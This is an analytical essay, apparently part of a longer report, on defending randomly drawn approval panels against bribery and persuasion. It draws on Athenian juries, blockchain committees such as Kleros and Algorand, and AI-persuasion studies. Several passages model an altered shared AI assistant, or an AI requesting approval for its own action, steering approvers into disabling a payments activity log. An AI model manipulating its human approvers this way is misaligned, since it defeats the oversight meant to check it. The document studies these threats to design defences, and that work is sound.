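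Sometimes models do differ. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a study of 62 tasks, found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini (0.12), while the other leading models averaged 0.90. But Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of all 36 pairs in Kohli's test (0.60), and Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 between their forecasting errors. The model versions and tasks differed between studies, and an organisation can't apply a figure from one kind of question to its own requests.

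Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a unanimous panel looks the same whether its members are all right or all wrong. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If they had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

### Estimating ρ from past decisions

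An organisation can estimate ρ if several approvers have judged the same harmful requests and it knows what each of them decided. It needs two numbers: the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which estimates μ, and the share of pairs of approvers, judging the same request, who both wrongly approved it. Then:

ρ = (share of pairs who both approved − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

Suppose 10 approvers each judge the same 20 harmful test requests, which makes 200 decisions and 900 pairs of decisions on the same request. Two requests fool nine people each, four fool two each and 14 fool one each. That is 40 wrong approvals, so μ is 0.2. The two requests that fool nine people produce 72 pairs of wrong approvals, and the four that fool two people produce one pair each. The total is 76 pairs, or 8.4% of the 900, and the formula gives ρ = 0.28.

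The organisation can also count panels of three directly instead of using the model, much as He and colleagues did with their committees. Here all three members approved in 168 of the 2,400 possible panels, or 7.0%. The beta-binomial formula with ρ = 0.28 gives 4.6%, so the count is worth doing where the data allow it.

Real records usually contain less data. When every member must approve, the system may stop asking after the first refusal, so nobody learns what the others would have said. It should collect every member's answer anyway. The number of requests also matters. Kohli's estimate stabilized only after about 200 items.

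A more serious problem is that nearly all of the estimate comes from two requests. Without them, the approvers have an error rate of 12% and a correlation slightly below zero, so they look independent. If one request in ten were as misleading as those two, a record of 20 requests would still have about a 12% chance of containing none. A deliberate campaign may be rarer than that, and many organisations will never have faced one. Their records consist of ordinary mistakes, which tend to have causes that affect one approver at a time, such as tiredness, haste or a misread figure. A campaign adds a cause that all approvers share, and the attacker chooses the request and timing to suit it. Ordinary records can therefore give a ρ near zero for a pool whose members would be misled together.

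A single average can also mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse. An organisation should calculate ρ for each group of people who share a team, an office or a tool, as well as for the whole pool.

Tests that imitate a campaign give a better estimate of ρ, but one test is not enough, because ρ measures how much the conversion rate varies from one false summary to another. If 30 approvers see the same false summary and 15 of them approve, the organisation learns only how persuasive that summary was. It needs several exercises with different stories, and even five or six will give only a rough estimate. Until it has more, it is safer to calculate the risk for a range of values. If μ is 0.2, the chance of three wrong approvals rises from 1.9% when ρ is 0.1 to 8.8%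 when ρ is 0.5.

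## Choosing when to draw the panel

An organisation can change the time of the draw right away, while learning how its approvers fail together may take a year of exercises. The timing determines how long an attacker knows the names before the vote, but it matters much less if the attacker started working on the whole pool months earlier.

### Four moments

An attack on a panel involves four events: the attacker's influence begins, the request becomes known, the organisation draws the panel, and the panel decides. The attacker who wants to switch off the activity log on a payments server for a weekend alters the shared assistant in early September and files the request at nine on a Monday morning in October. The panel decides at four o'clock that Friday. The organisation can't control when the influence begins, but it can draw the panel at almost any time before the vote.

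If the organization names a panel for each week and publishes the names the Friday before, the attacker has seven days to try to win over three known people. It can also read the list before deciding whether to file a request at all. An attacker who has already won over 15 of the 60 approvers can wait for a week when all three panelists are on its side. Each week's panel has a 1.3% chance of that, so the attacker has an even chance of seeing such a panel within a year. It then files a single request, so there are no earlier refusals to alert anyone.

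If the organisation draws the panel after the request arrives, the attacker can no longer time the request to get a favourable panel. It still knows the panel members' names between the draw and the vote, a period that may last minutes or days.

| Time of the draw | Can the attacker see the panel before filing? | Time between names and vote |
|---|---|---|
| Friday of the week before | Yes | 7 days |
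| Monday noon, after the request arrives | No | about 4 days |
| Friday, half an hour before the vote | No | 30 minutes |

An attacker who wrote the request knows the question whichever of these draws is used. An attacker who wants someone else's request approved, such as a thief hoping to exploit a colleague's genuine maintenance request, learns the question when the request arrives or leaks.

### When a late draw works

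A late draw defeats targeted influence if the time between the draw and the decision is too short for an attacker to win over an approver, and the attacker could not have won over the panel's members before the draw.

Thirty minutes is too short for an attacker who needs two days to find an approver's weak point and arrange a bribe, but a persuasive AI system might not need a bribe. The median conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes. A model can talk to all three panel members at once, so half an hour is enough for two conversations of that length with each of them.

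Shortening the gap further doesn't help much, because the panel needs time to understand the request. Members who first see a 40-page document ten minutes before the vote will probably rely on the assistant's summary, which helps an attacker who has altered the assistant. Judging a difficult request takes hours, which may be far longer than an attacker needs to persuade the members. The organisation can instead cut off contact during the gap. If the members go straight from the draw to a room with the request on paper and no phones, the attacker can't talk to them however long they take.

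The other half of the condition concerns the time before the draw. Write L for the time between the attacker learning the question and the draw, and p for the number of people the attacker can work on at once. If everyone approached gives in, the attacker wins over

m = p × L / w

people, up to the size of the pool. A lone fixer who needs two days per person and has 30 days gets 15 of the 60 approvers, and so a 1.3% chance that the panel consists entirely of bribed people. With six days, the fixer gets three people and the chance falls to 1 in 34,220. An AI system that can talk to all 60 at once has p = 60 and gets through the pool in 14 minutes. Not everyone will give in, of course, but a later draw won't change how many do.

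### Athens chose its juries on the morning of the trial

The Athenian courts had to protect juries of several hundred men from bribery. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, an account of the city's government traditionally attributed to Aristotle, dates the problem to the introduction of pay for jurors under Pericles. It says that Anytus, a commander on trial for losing Pylos, was the first man to bribe a jury, and that he was acquitted.

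In the fifth century BC, according to the legal historian Lanni, Athens had a panel of 6,000 potential jurors. Those who wanted to serve on a given day lined up at the courts, which seated them in order until the benches were full. A briber presumably needed only to get his men to the front of the queue. In the fourth century the city drew its jurors by lot on the day they served.

In Aristotle's account of the draw, each juror dropped a boxwood ticket with his name on it into a chest at his tribe's entrance. An official then drew black and white dice to decide which jurors would serve. Every man chosen took a lettered counter from a vase, which assigned him to a court, and an attendant gave him a staff in that court's colour so that he could be spotted if he entered a different one. The officials drew lots to assign the presiding magistrates only after the courts were full, so that "no one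 may know which court he will have".

A juror learned his court on the day of the trial, which began immediately, and he voted before going home. A briber therefore had a few hours at most, while the juror sat on a bench in public. The litigants could use that time to persuade him, but they spoke in front of each other, and a water-clock limited their speeches. An organisation could do something similar by giving the requester a fixed time to speak and then giving someone else the same time to argue against approval.

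The size of the juries helped too. Most juries had 500 members, and a tied vote went to the defendant, so a defendant needed 250 votes. If the jury was a fair sample of the 6,000, a man who had bribed 300 of them could expect about 25 on his jury. To expect 250, he would have had to bribe 3,000.

Drawing jurors by lot in Athens offered no protection against an opinion that the whole city shared. After the sea battle of Arginusae in 406 BC, the Assembly, which was open to citizens generally, condemned eight generals in a single vote. Aristotle, who gives the number as ten, blames speakers who had stirred up the people's anger. A jury drawn by lot from the same angry citizens would probably have reached the same verdict.

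### Committees that vote before anyone can find them

Algorand goes further than Athens by hiding who is on a committee until its members vote. That is enough for a job that takes one message. But certifying a batch of payments takes several rounds of messages, and after the first round the attacker would know every member and could corrupt them all before the next.

Chen and Micali therefore designed the procedure so that a completely new group can take over at every round. The members of one group don't know who will be in the next and pass it no private information. An office that approves dangerous actions in stages could do the same by drawing a fresh panel for the final approval and giving it only the written record. An attacker who identified the first panel and spent a week working on its members would have gained nothing, provided the written record is accurate.

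However, people and machines both need some notice. *Blockene* (Satija, Mehra and colleagues, 2020) describes a digital ledger that runs on ordinary smartphones, with a new committee of about 2,000 users for each batch. Checking for selection before every batch would drain a phone's battery, so Blockene derives each committee from the state of the ledger ten batches earlier, and a phone needs to check only once every 12 to 15 minutes. The drawback is that members can learn of their selection up to ten batches ahead, and the servers that store the ledger can identify them a few minutes before they serve.

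Satija and colleagues argue that this window is harmless. They say an attacker who sees a phone's network address can't easily use it to send the owner an offer, and an untampered app would ignore the message anyway. This amounts to claiming that w is longer than g. They also argue that members won't use the notice to look for a bribe, because that would contradict the assumption that most users are honest. This second argument depends on that assumption, which doesn't establish how a real person would react to an offer made in advance to anyone who happens to be chosen.

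Blockene gives less notice to the few committee members who may propose the contents of the next batch. It picks them using the batch just completed, so an attacker can't identify them until the last minute. An approval panel could also mix early and late draws. The organisation could name two members on Monday, so that they can study the request, and draw the third just before the vote. If all three must approve, an attacker who has won over the first two still needs the third. That one late draw protects the decision about as well as three would against an attacker who can't work on the whole pool in advance.

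The closest parallel to that rule in the ledger literature is the any-trust group in Feng, Mai and Tang's *Scalable and Adaptively Secure Any-Trust Distributed Key Generation and All-hands Checkpointing* (2023). The design assumes only that at least one member of the group is honest, without specifying which. It creates shared cryptographic keys with a group of about 38 members, and they estimate that a comparable earlier design needs a committee of about 6,000. But an attacker who knows the members of a small group can easily corrupt all of them. The design therefore draws the group in secret, and assumes that an attacker can't retract a message an honest member has already sent.

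*Secret Quorums* (Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi) drops that last assumption. Its attacker controls how fast messages travel, so it can see a vote before most of the network does, instantly corrupt the voter and erase the vote. If the group is small, the attacker can repeat this until too few votes survive to complete the decision. The paper's remedy is a proof that shows some eligible member cast the vote, but not which one. The attacker can then do no better than corrupt members at random.

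That attack stops a decision, but an attacker who wants a harmful request approved has to remove refusals. An approval system has the same weakness if it shows who has refused while the others are still deciding, because the requester or an impatient manager can then press that person to reconsider. The organisation can prevent this by collecting all votes before showing any, treating each as final, and announcing only the result, though auditors can still see the names.

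All these designs limit how much of the population the attacker may control. The limit is a third of the users (or of the money) for Algorand, just under half the participants for Feng and colleagues, and a fixed number of corrupted machines for Perion and colleagues. Satija and colleagues at least explain why they think their limit is realistic: with millions of users, corrupting a large share of them is hard. That is plausible if the attacker has to corrupt each user separately, but not if all of them read the ledger from one source the attacker could alter. Blockene guards against this by having each phone read the same data from about 25 servers. An approval panel has no such protection if its members all ask the same assistant.

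### How much early influence is left by the vote

An attacker who persuades the whole pool in advance doesn't need to know who will be on the panel, but the persuasion has to last until the vote. Most of its effect seems to fade within weeks or months.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people from their opinion experiments the same questions again, and 2,782 answered, a median of 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI had originally shifted opinions by 12.9 points out of 100, and 1.9 points of that shift remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

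Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the persuasive effect remained. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. An experiment on American voters' opinions of Trump and Harris found that about a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

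These experiments used different models and questions, so their results don't form a single curve, but they suggest that the loss slows over time. If an effect shrank to 40% of its original size in the first month and kept shrinking at that rate, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the longest follow-up found about 14%.

The next table applies those shares to the 21-point effect of one openly persuasive conversation in Kalla's experiment. It keeps the 5% base rate and assumes that the attacker talked to each of the 60 approvers once and that the approvers decide independently.

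| Time since the conversation | Effect remaining | Conversion rate | All three approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 21 points | 26% | 1.8% |
| One month (40% left) | 8.4 points | 13.4% | 0.24% |
| Ten months (14% left) | 2.9 points | 7.9% | 0.05% |
| No conversation | 0 | 5% | 0.0125% |

A single round of persuasion is therefore a poor strategy for an attacker who doesn't know when the vote will be. After a month it has lost almost 90% of its effect on the panel, and after ten months the risk is only about four times what it would have been with no attack.

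False beliefs may last longer than opinions. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, an AI used facts and counterarguments to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the effect had not faded after two months. Later reading would tend to support that change, because it was towards the truth. An approver persuaded that a supplier passed a security audit it actually failed may also keep that belief until someone mentions the failure, but the experiment didn't test that.

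To keep opinions shifted, the attacker has to repeat the persuasion, and repetition does seem to work in general. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites many years of studies showing that repeating a message strongly affects how audiences see it, and more recent studies in which media exposure influenced attitudes and behaviour over the long term. It also notes that opinions tend to change slowly once formed. It is unknown whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or strengthen the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work.

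A human campaigner could find time for sixty 14-minute conversations, which take 14 hours, or two working days a month. But they would struggle to explain why they kept talking to every approver about activity logs. An assistant doesn't need an excuse, because the approvers open it themselves, some of them every day.

In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of quiet argument moved people by only about one percentage point, so the assistant's daily contact with approvers has limited influence. To get the effect of a direct conversation, the assistant has to discuss the actual request with the approver. It usually gets that chance after the draw, when a panel member opens the document and asks for a summary.

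An altered assistant therefore avoids the problem of fading almost entirely. The attacker made the change in September, but the persuasion happens on Friday afternoon, minutes before the vote. A doctored file in a shared folder works the same way. An organisation that draws its panel at the last minute and then sends the members to their usual tools loses most of the benefit of drawing late.

Fading can help a defender against campaigns that don't control such a tool. If the organisation waits an unpredictable time before drawing the panel, the attacker has to keep repeating the campaign or let its effect fade, and each round is another chance for someone to notice. If each monthly round has a 10% chance of being reported, a year-long campaign has a 72% chance of discovery. The wait should come before the draw, because a delay afterwards gives the attacker time to work on the approvers who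 were chosen.

### Keeping the question secret

An organisation can also hide the question the panel will decide. An attacker who knows the names but not the request can bribe people to approve anything, but can't prepare arguments. An attacker who knows neither can only try to make the pool more relaxed about security in general, and Kalla's result suggests this achieves little. Secrecy therefore shortens L in the earlier formula, the time the attacker has to target the pool with the right message.

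This protects against outsiders who want a request approved. It doesn't protect against a malicious requester, who knew the question before anyone else, or against an AI system asking permission for its own action. The organisation can still hide from such a requester how the panel will examine the request. If a document rests on ten factual claims, one of them false, and the panel checks three at random against their sources, it will catch the false one 30% of the time. The requester can't know in advance which claims the panel will check.

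Secrecy has a cost, because colleagues who never see a request can't warn anyone about it. Suppose each approver who reads the payments request has a 5% chance of noticing that it would switch off the log, independently of the others. If all 60 read it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them notices. If only the three panel members read it, the chance is 14%. (Approvers who use the same assistant will tend to miss the same things, so the real advantage of 60 readers is smaller than this.)

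The organisation can keep some of both benefits by drawing the panel, cutting it off from outside contact, and only then publishing the request to the rest of the pool, with an hour for anyone to object. The attacker learns nothing useful from the publication because it can no longer reach the panel. An attacker who wants approval also gains little from a channel that carries only objections, although one who wants to block a sound request could flood it.

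### Who controls the draw

A late, secret draw gives no protection if the attacker can influence its result. Suppose someone in the office runs the selection software and can quietly run it again. If 15 of the 60 approvers are on the attacker's side, it takes about 75 runs on average to draw a panel of three from among them. If only three are, it takes about 34,000 runs, which a short script could do in seconds, so an attacker who controls the draw needs only three approvers.

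Chen and Micali found the same danger in ledgers that use the latest batch of payments to choose who proposes the next one. An attacker who proposes a batch can change it slightly, such as by including a different payment, see who would be chosen next, and keep trying. They warn that someone controlling a thousandth of the money in the system could thereby ensure that every later proposer was corrupt. Algorand therefore draws from a separate, constantly updated number that the attacker can neither predict nor influence.

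Blockene closes two further loopholes. Its lottery uses each member's digital signature, and some signature methods include a random ingredient that would let a member sign repeatedly until they won, so Satija and colleagues chose a method that prevents this. They also make new users wait for 40 batches before serving, because an attacker could otherwise generate identities until some would win a particular draw. An organisation can do the same by fixing the list of approvers well before each draw, so that nobody can add a friend to the pool once a request is pending.

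The Athenians also used a lottery to choose the people who handled the tickets. Aristotle explains that if the same man always hung up the tickets, he might tamper with the results. After the jury had sat down, the Athenians drew lots to choose the man in charge of the water-clock and those who counted the votes.

A modern office can make the draw checkable with a few steps:

1. Before the request arrives, it publishes the numbered list of approvers, the formula that turns a random number into three names, and a sealed code for a secret number. The code commits the organisation to that secret number without revealing it.
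2. At the time of the draw it combines the secret with a public number that nobody involved can control, such as the result of a national lottery or the random values that, according to Feng and colleagues, most digital ledgers make available.
3. After the vote it reveals the secret, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

The public number stops the holder of the secret from steering the draw, and outsiders can't work out the names without the secret. The holder can still see the panel as soon as the public number appears, so the organisation has to trust that person or software not to leak the names during the gap. If an AI system may be the attacker, the secret should be stored where that system can't read it.

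The organisation needs a rule for replacing approvers who are busy when a panel is drawn at short notice. Suppose the attacker has won over 15 of the 60 approvers and that these 15 make sure they are always free, while only 30 of the other 45 can come at half an hour's notice. The panel is then effectively drawn from 45 people, and the chance that the attacker controls all three members rises from 1.3% to 3.2%. The organisation can limit this by requiring approvers to keep certain hours free and by recording each replacement and the reason for it. It should investigate if the same few people keep stepping in.

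## Offers that pay whoever is drawn

An attacker with money can get past a late draw without persuading anyone or learning who is on the panel. It offers everyone in the pool $50,000 if they serve on the panel for a particular request and approve it. The attacker pays nothing to approvers who aren't drawn.

Suppose that each of the 60 approvers would approve the harmful request for $50,000. Buying all of them before the draw would cost $3 million, but the announced offer costs $150,000, because only the three people drawn can collect. With a pool of 6,000, buying everyone would cost $300 million, but the offer would still cost $150,000, because its cost is the panel size multiplied by the price of a vote.

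Under a majority rule the attacker needs fewer votes. Schuh calculates that an attacker must bribe (k + 1)/2 members of an odd jury of k to win a majority, paying each at least the fees the juror forgoes plus the deposit the juror loses. That means 4 bribes for a jury of 7, 8 for a jury of 15 and 16 for a jury of 31, no matter how many jurors have signed up.

In *How Hard is Bribery in Elections with Randomly Selected Voters*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that even when a briber pays before the draw, random selection doesn't make it much harder to work out whom to pay if there are few candidates. An approval panel fits this case because its only options are "approve" and "refuse".

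The attacker needs a way to contact the pool. According to *How to Bribe a Roman Jury*, a Roman magistrate published the names of eligible jurors every year from about 122 BC, which made them easier to bribe. An organisation that publishes its list of approvers so that outsiders can check the draw helps bribers in the same way. It could instead publish code numbers and tell each approver only their own number.

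### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

Some systems pay voters for agreeing with each other, and an attacker can sometimes control the result without spending any money. One is SchellingCoin, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the digital ledger Ethereum. It asks people a factual question, such as whether it rained in Paris this morning, and pays those who vote with the majority. Each voter expects the others to tell the truth, so telling the truth is the best way to match them.

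*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) made public an attack on this arrangement that Andrew Miller devised. Suppose the true answer is "no" and voters earn P for matching the majority. The attacker promises to pay everyone who votes "yes" P plus a little extra, written ε, but only if "yes" loses.

| | You vote no | You vote yes, no attack | You vote yes, with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote no | P | 0 | P + ε |
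| Most others vote yes | 0 | P | P |

With P at $100 and ε at $1, a voter who expects "no" to win earns $100 by voting "no" and $101 by voting "yes". A voter who expects "yes" to win earns nothing by voting "no" and $100 by voting "yes". Anyone who cares only about the money therefore votes "yes", even if they are certain the attack will fail. "Yes" then wins, and the attacker owes nothing.

On a jury of three, the attacker doesn't risk much either. If "yes" loses, at most one juror voted for it, so the attacker owes at most $101, whether the pool has 60 people or 3,000. But if the other two jurors split, the offer gives the third no financial reason to vote "yes". That juror's vote decides the majority and earns $100 either way, so a juror who cares at all about the truth can vote "no".

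Buterin considers several replies:

- Voters could put down a large deposit and lose more of it the closer the vote is. If a losing voter forfeits $1,000, the attacker has to promise more than $1,100. The attack still works, but only for someone who can show they have that much money.
- A later round of voting could decide who gets rewarded for the current one, so that the attacker has to corrupt every future round too. Buterin points out that if the attacker really pays for one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to cooperate.
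- Voters could agree to vote "no" slightly more often than "yes", so that the truth wins and the "yes" voters collect the bribe. If the bribe is high enough, though, each of them does better by always voting "yes", and the agreement collapses.

Buterin also notes that Bitcoin has the same weakness. Its miners, who add blocks of payments to the ledger, earn 25 new bitcoins for working on the version that wins and nothing otherwise. An attacker could therefore promise 25.01 bitcoins to miners who back a fraudulent version if it loses. Bitcoin has survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners are altruistic that attackers can't be sure of success. Buterin thinks schemes like SchellingCoin may survive in practice for the same reason.

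A failed attack can be very expensive when there are many voters. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that the attacker may have to pay almost half of them. Someone who stands to lose from the false answer can make a rival offer, and the attacker then has to raise its own offer or risk having to pay. The attacker is also at a disadvantage because some voters will be honest whatever the offer and others will never hear of it. A reply to the post cites the takeover battle between Unocal and Mesa Petroleum, in which both sides made offers of this kind to shareholders.

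### Buying a committee that dislikes the proposal

Salaried approvers don't usually get a bonus for agreeing with each other, but an attacker may still be able to bribe a committee for very little money. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it for a very low price and needs two of their three votes. Each neighbour would be $50,000 worse off if the sale went through.

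The developer promises each of the three neighbours a penny for voting yes, plus $50,000 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive gets the same result either way, so the penny makes voting yes slightly better. A neighbour whose vote is decisive gets full compensation as well as the penny. All three therefore vote yes, which means no single vote is decisive. The developer pays three pennies for a decision that costs the neighbours $150,000, whereas a single owner would have wanted $50,000 to agree.

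Dal Bó's result holds for committees of any size and for any majority rule short of unanimity. Requiring all three approvers to agree protects the panel from both kinds of free capture. Every yes vote is then decisive, so the developer has to pay $150,000. The P + epsilon promise also fails, because the attacker pays only if the request is rejected, and an approver who expects the other two to approve would make it pass by joining them.

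Bribes can be cheap even when payment doesn't depend on casting the decisive vote. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a buyer who pays each member for voting yes and doesn't know how much each one dislikes the proposal. Suppose each member's loss is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000 and two votes out of three are enough. To be certain of winning with two bribes, the buyer has to offer $100,000 each, or $200,000 in total. If the buyer bribes all three, just under $30,000 each is enough, or about $89,000 in total, because each member knows the others also have offers and so their own vote is less likely to decide the outcome.

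That discount depends on members knowing about each other's offers. In an earlier version of the work, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (2019), Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that a buyer who makes the offers privately must again pay $200,000. They use the model to explain how the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tampered with a jury in 1962. Hoffa's middlemen approached as many jurors as they could, offered little, and continued after one juror had reported an approach. The model fits the case only loosely, because one dissenting juror is enough to prevent a conviction in an American federal trial.

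### How Kleros defends its juries

Kleros is an online court that draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its digital tokens, and those who deposit more are more likely to be drawn. Its design paper, *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), describes a hypothetical dispute over a website, settled by three jurors from a pool of almost 3,000. Jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their deposit to those who voted for it.

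The Kleros paper acknowledges that "Bribing a small jury is relatively easy", and Kleros relies on appeals to make it expensive. Each appeal goes to a jury with one more than twice as many members, so the juries have 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 members. Buying a majority of each takes 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 people, or 62 over five rounds. To control the whole court, an attacker would have to bribe the holders of more than half of all the tokens. Appeals therefore make the cost of bribery depend on the size of the pool again, provided that someone keeps paying for them. Each appeal costs roughly twice as much as the last, so Kleros lets outsiders fund a side in return for a share of the other side's stake if the side they fund wins.

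Appeals also raise what a juror can earn by refusing a bribe. By the paper's formula, if the fee is $100 per juror and each juror has a $1,000 deposit at risk, three jurors who all vote for the eventual ruling get $100 each. If two jurors take a bribe, the third votes honestly, and an appeal reverses the decision, the honest juror gets all three fees and the other two jurors' deposits, a total of $2,300.

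People tried the P + epsilon attack on Kleros in 2018, during a pilot in which jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog from a popular internet joke. Kleros reported in *Doges on Trial Part 3* that the pilot had shown "a fair amount of resistance" to these attacks. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) still classes P + epsilon as a theoretical attack.

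Kleros' *Doges on Trial* is weak evidence about a serious attack. Its figures show that only 49 addresses had ever put down a deposit, and that a typical session had about 18 or 19. Jurors cast 905 votes and earned a total of about 9 ether, Ethereum's currency. A briber would have had far more reason to persist if the jurors had been guarding a bank transfer.

An approval panel can't copy the appeal system directly, because a harmful approval often has no losing party who knows about it. An organisation could instead send some approved requests to a second panel before they take effect. If the second panel has seven members and all must approve, an attacker paying $50,000 a vote needs $500,000 instead of $150,000 to get one of those requests through.

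### Votes that are hard to sell

Another defence is to stop the buyer from finding out whether a ballot it buys will count. In Chaum's *Random-Sample Voting*, the organisers select a small random group of voters, keep their identities secret until the voting is over and post them ballots. Anyone else who is eligible can ask for a decoy ballot, which looks real but isn't counted. The owner gets separate proof that it is a decoy, and can sell it to a buyer who can't tell the difference.

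If decoy owners sell nine ballots for every real one, a buyer who pays $100 a ballot spends $1,000 on each vote that counts. Chaum wants the organisers to watch the market and supply enough decoys to keep the price too low to tempt real voters.

*Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (2017) describes a buyer who can get around this with a large enough budget. The buyer offers a menu of terms designed so that real and decoy ballot holders choose differently, and drops any district where a decoy holder departs from the expected choice. The buyer has to know roughly how many real voters each district has, which is easy to guess according to the paper.

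Decoys would be of little use to an approval panel, because the attacker can usually see whether a request passed. For example, if the request was to turn off the activity log on the payments server, the attacker can check whether the log is off.

Hiding the votes doesn't reliably prevent bribery either. Kleros jurors submit sealed votes and reveal them later, which stops them from copying each other. But a juror who wants a bribe can prove the vote to the buyer, for example by handing over the secret value that unseals it. Schuh's design has the same weakness. Preventing this requires a system in which voters can't prove how they voted even if they want to.

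### What an office panel has to worry about

Salaried approvers have no reward P for an attacker to exploit unless their employer rewards them for matching the majority. An organisation does this if it rates approvers by how often they agree with their colleagues, or demands an explanation only from the person who refuses. It can instead reward them for catching harmful test requests, whose right answers it knows.

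Approvers also risk dismissal or prosecution for taking a bribe. Suppose an approver earns $100,000 a year and sees a one-in-ten chance of discovery followed by five years without pay. Approving then has an expected cost of $50,000, whether or not the request passes. Suppose each approver would also lose $20,000 if the request passed. Under Dal Bó's analysis, buying a majority of three costs $140,000, and buying all three costs $210,000. Without the personal risk, the majority would cost almost nothing.

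Personal accountability only works if someone can see who approved what, which conflicts with a secret ballot. Dal Bó recommends secrecy unless the pressure on individual voters is strong and well informed. Letting auditors, but not outsiders, see the votes could provide both accountability and secrecy. But when all three approvers must agree, the attacker can infer from a passed request that each of them voted yes.

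The attacker can make payment depend on success, but that makes its offer less attractive. *B-Privacy* (2025) shows that doubling a vote's effect on the voter's chance of being paid halves the bribe needed. An approver who thinks that each of the other two has a 60% chance of accepting sees only a 36% chance that both will. Covering a $50,000 personal risk then takes a promise of about $139,000. If all three expect the others to accept, $50,000 is enough. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* also finds two stable outcomes for bribes that depend on success, one where everyone is honest and one where everyone takes the bribe.

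Payment seems to influence people when it depends on their decision. In *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016), two people competed for a prize and could bribe the referee. The bribes distorted the referee's judgement when the referee could keep only the winner's bribe, but not when the referee kept both. A gift sent to all 60 approvers in advance may therefore achieve less than a promise to pay the three who serve if they approve.

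The approvers also have to believe that promise, because they can hardly go to court if the attacker doesn't pay. Dal Bó assumes that the buyer will pay, perhaps to protect its reputation, and Buterin suggests using a trusted middleman or a self-executing contract on a digital ledger. Such a contract can read a Kleros vote directly, but it can't read an office's approval system, so somebody has to enter the result.

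Announcing the offer also gives the organisation a chance to hear of it. Even if each of the 60 approvers independently has only a 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. The offer has to identify the request, so one report is enough for the organisation to stop that request. A standing reward for reporting bribes would raise that chance, and the organisation would pay it only when somebody had made an offer.

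## What random selection still protects when everyone can be reached

If an attacker can persuade every approver equally well without anyone noticing, it does as well against a randomly selected panel as against a known one. Random selection is still worth keeping because it hides the names the attacker would need to tailor its approach, exposes a campaign to many more potential witnesses, and stops requesters and approvers from arranging friendly panels.

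### What the attacker loses without the names

An earlier example supposed that knowing the three panel members raised the attacker's conversion rate from 0.6 to 0.8, which made the draw worth 29.6 percentage points. The largest test of personalised AI persuasion suggests a much smaller gain. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 AI models try to persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. They tried three ways of using personal information:

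- adding the person's starting opinion, and their written reasons for it, to the model's instructions
- training the model on data that included those opinions and reasons, plus nine facts such as age, gender and party
- training a second model on all of this information to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies

Without personal information, a conversation shifted opinions by 8.5 points out of 100. Personal information added 0.43 points on average and never more than about 1 point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.3 points. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so the average gain from personal information was roughly equal to that of one or two extra claims.

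Tailoring a message helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as evidence that people don't differ much in which arguments persuade them. If so, an argument that works on one approver will probably work on the others.

Adding 0.43 points to a conversion rate of 60% raises the chance that all three approve from 21.6% to 22.1%. The gain may instead be proportional, since 0.43 is about 5% of 8.5. A 5% increase in the 58 points above a base rate of 2% would raise the chance to 24.9%. On these figures, withholding the names lowers the risk from a persuasive argument by half a point to about three points.

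Other studies disagree about personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 debate experiment led by Francesco Salvi, in which an AI with personal information about its opponent had 81.2% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater did. That would raise a conversion rate from 60% to 73%, and the panel risk from 21.6% to 39%. But because the comparison was with humans, the figure also includes any advantage the AI had without the information.

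In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so an attacker with poor information about the approvers might do better with one general message. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which highly customised AI messages worked no better than a single basic argument. Conversations had no advantage in that research either, though they did in the much larger British study.

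An attacker who controls the approvers' assistant can personalise its messages without knowing who is on the panel. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by the Princeton research centre CITP, explains that ChatGPT may remember where a user works and consider this when they ask whom to vote for. An altered assistant could use such memories to tailor its messages to whichever approver opens the request, and it could also adapt during the conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly adjusted to its users' bodily signals, and people rated it as more persuasive when it did.

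Random selection is more useful against threats, blackmail and cultivated friendship, which depend on knowing a particular person. Suppose each person who is threatened has a one in five chance of reporting it. If the attacker threatens three people, there is a 51% chance that nobody reports it. If it threatens 60, that chance falls to about one in 650,000.

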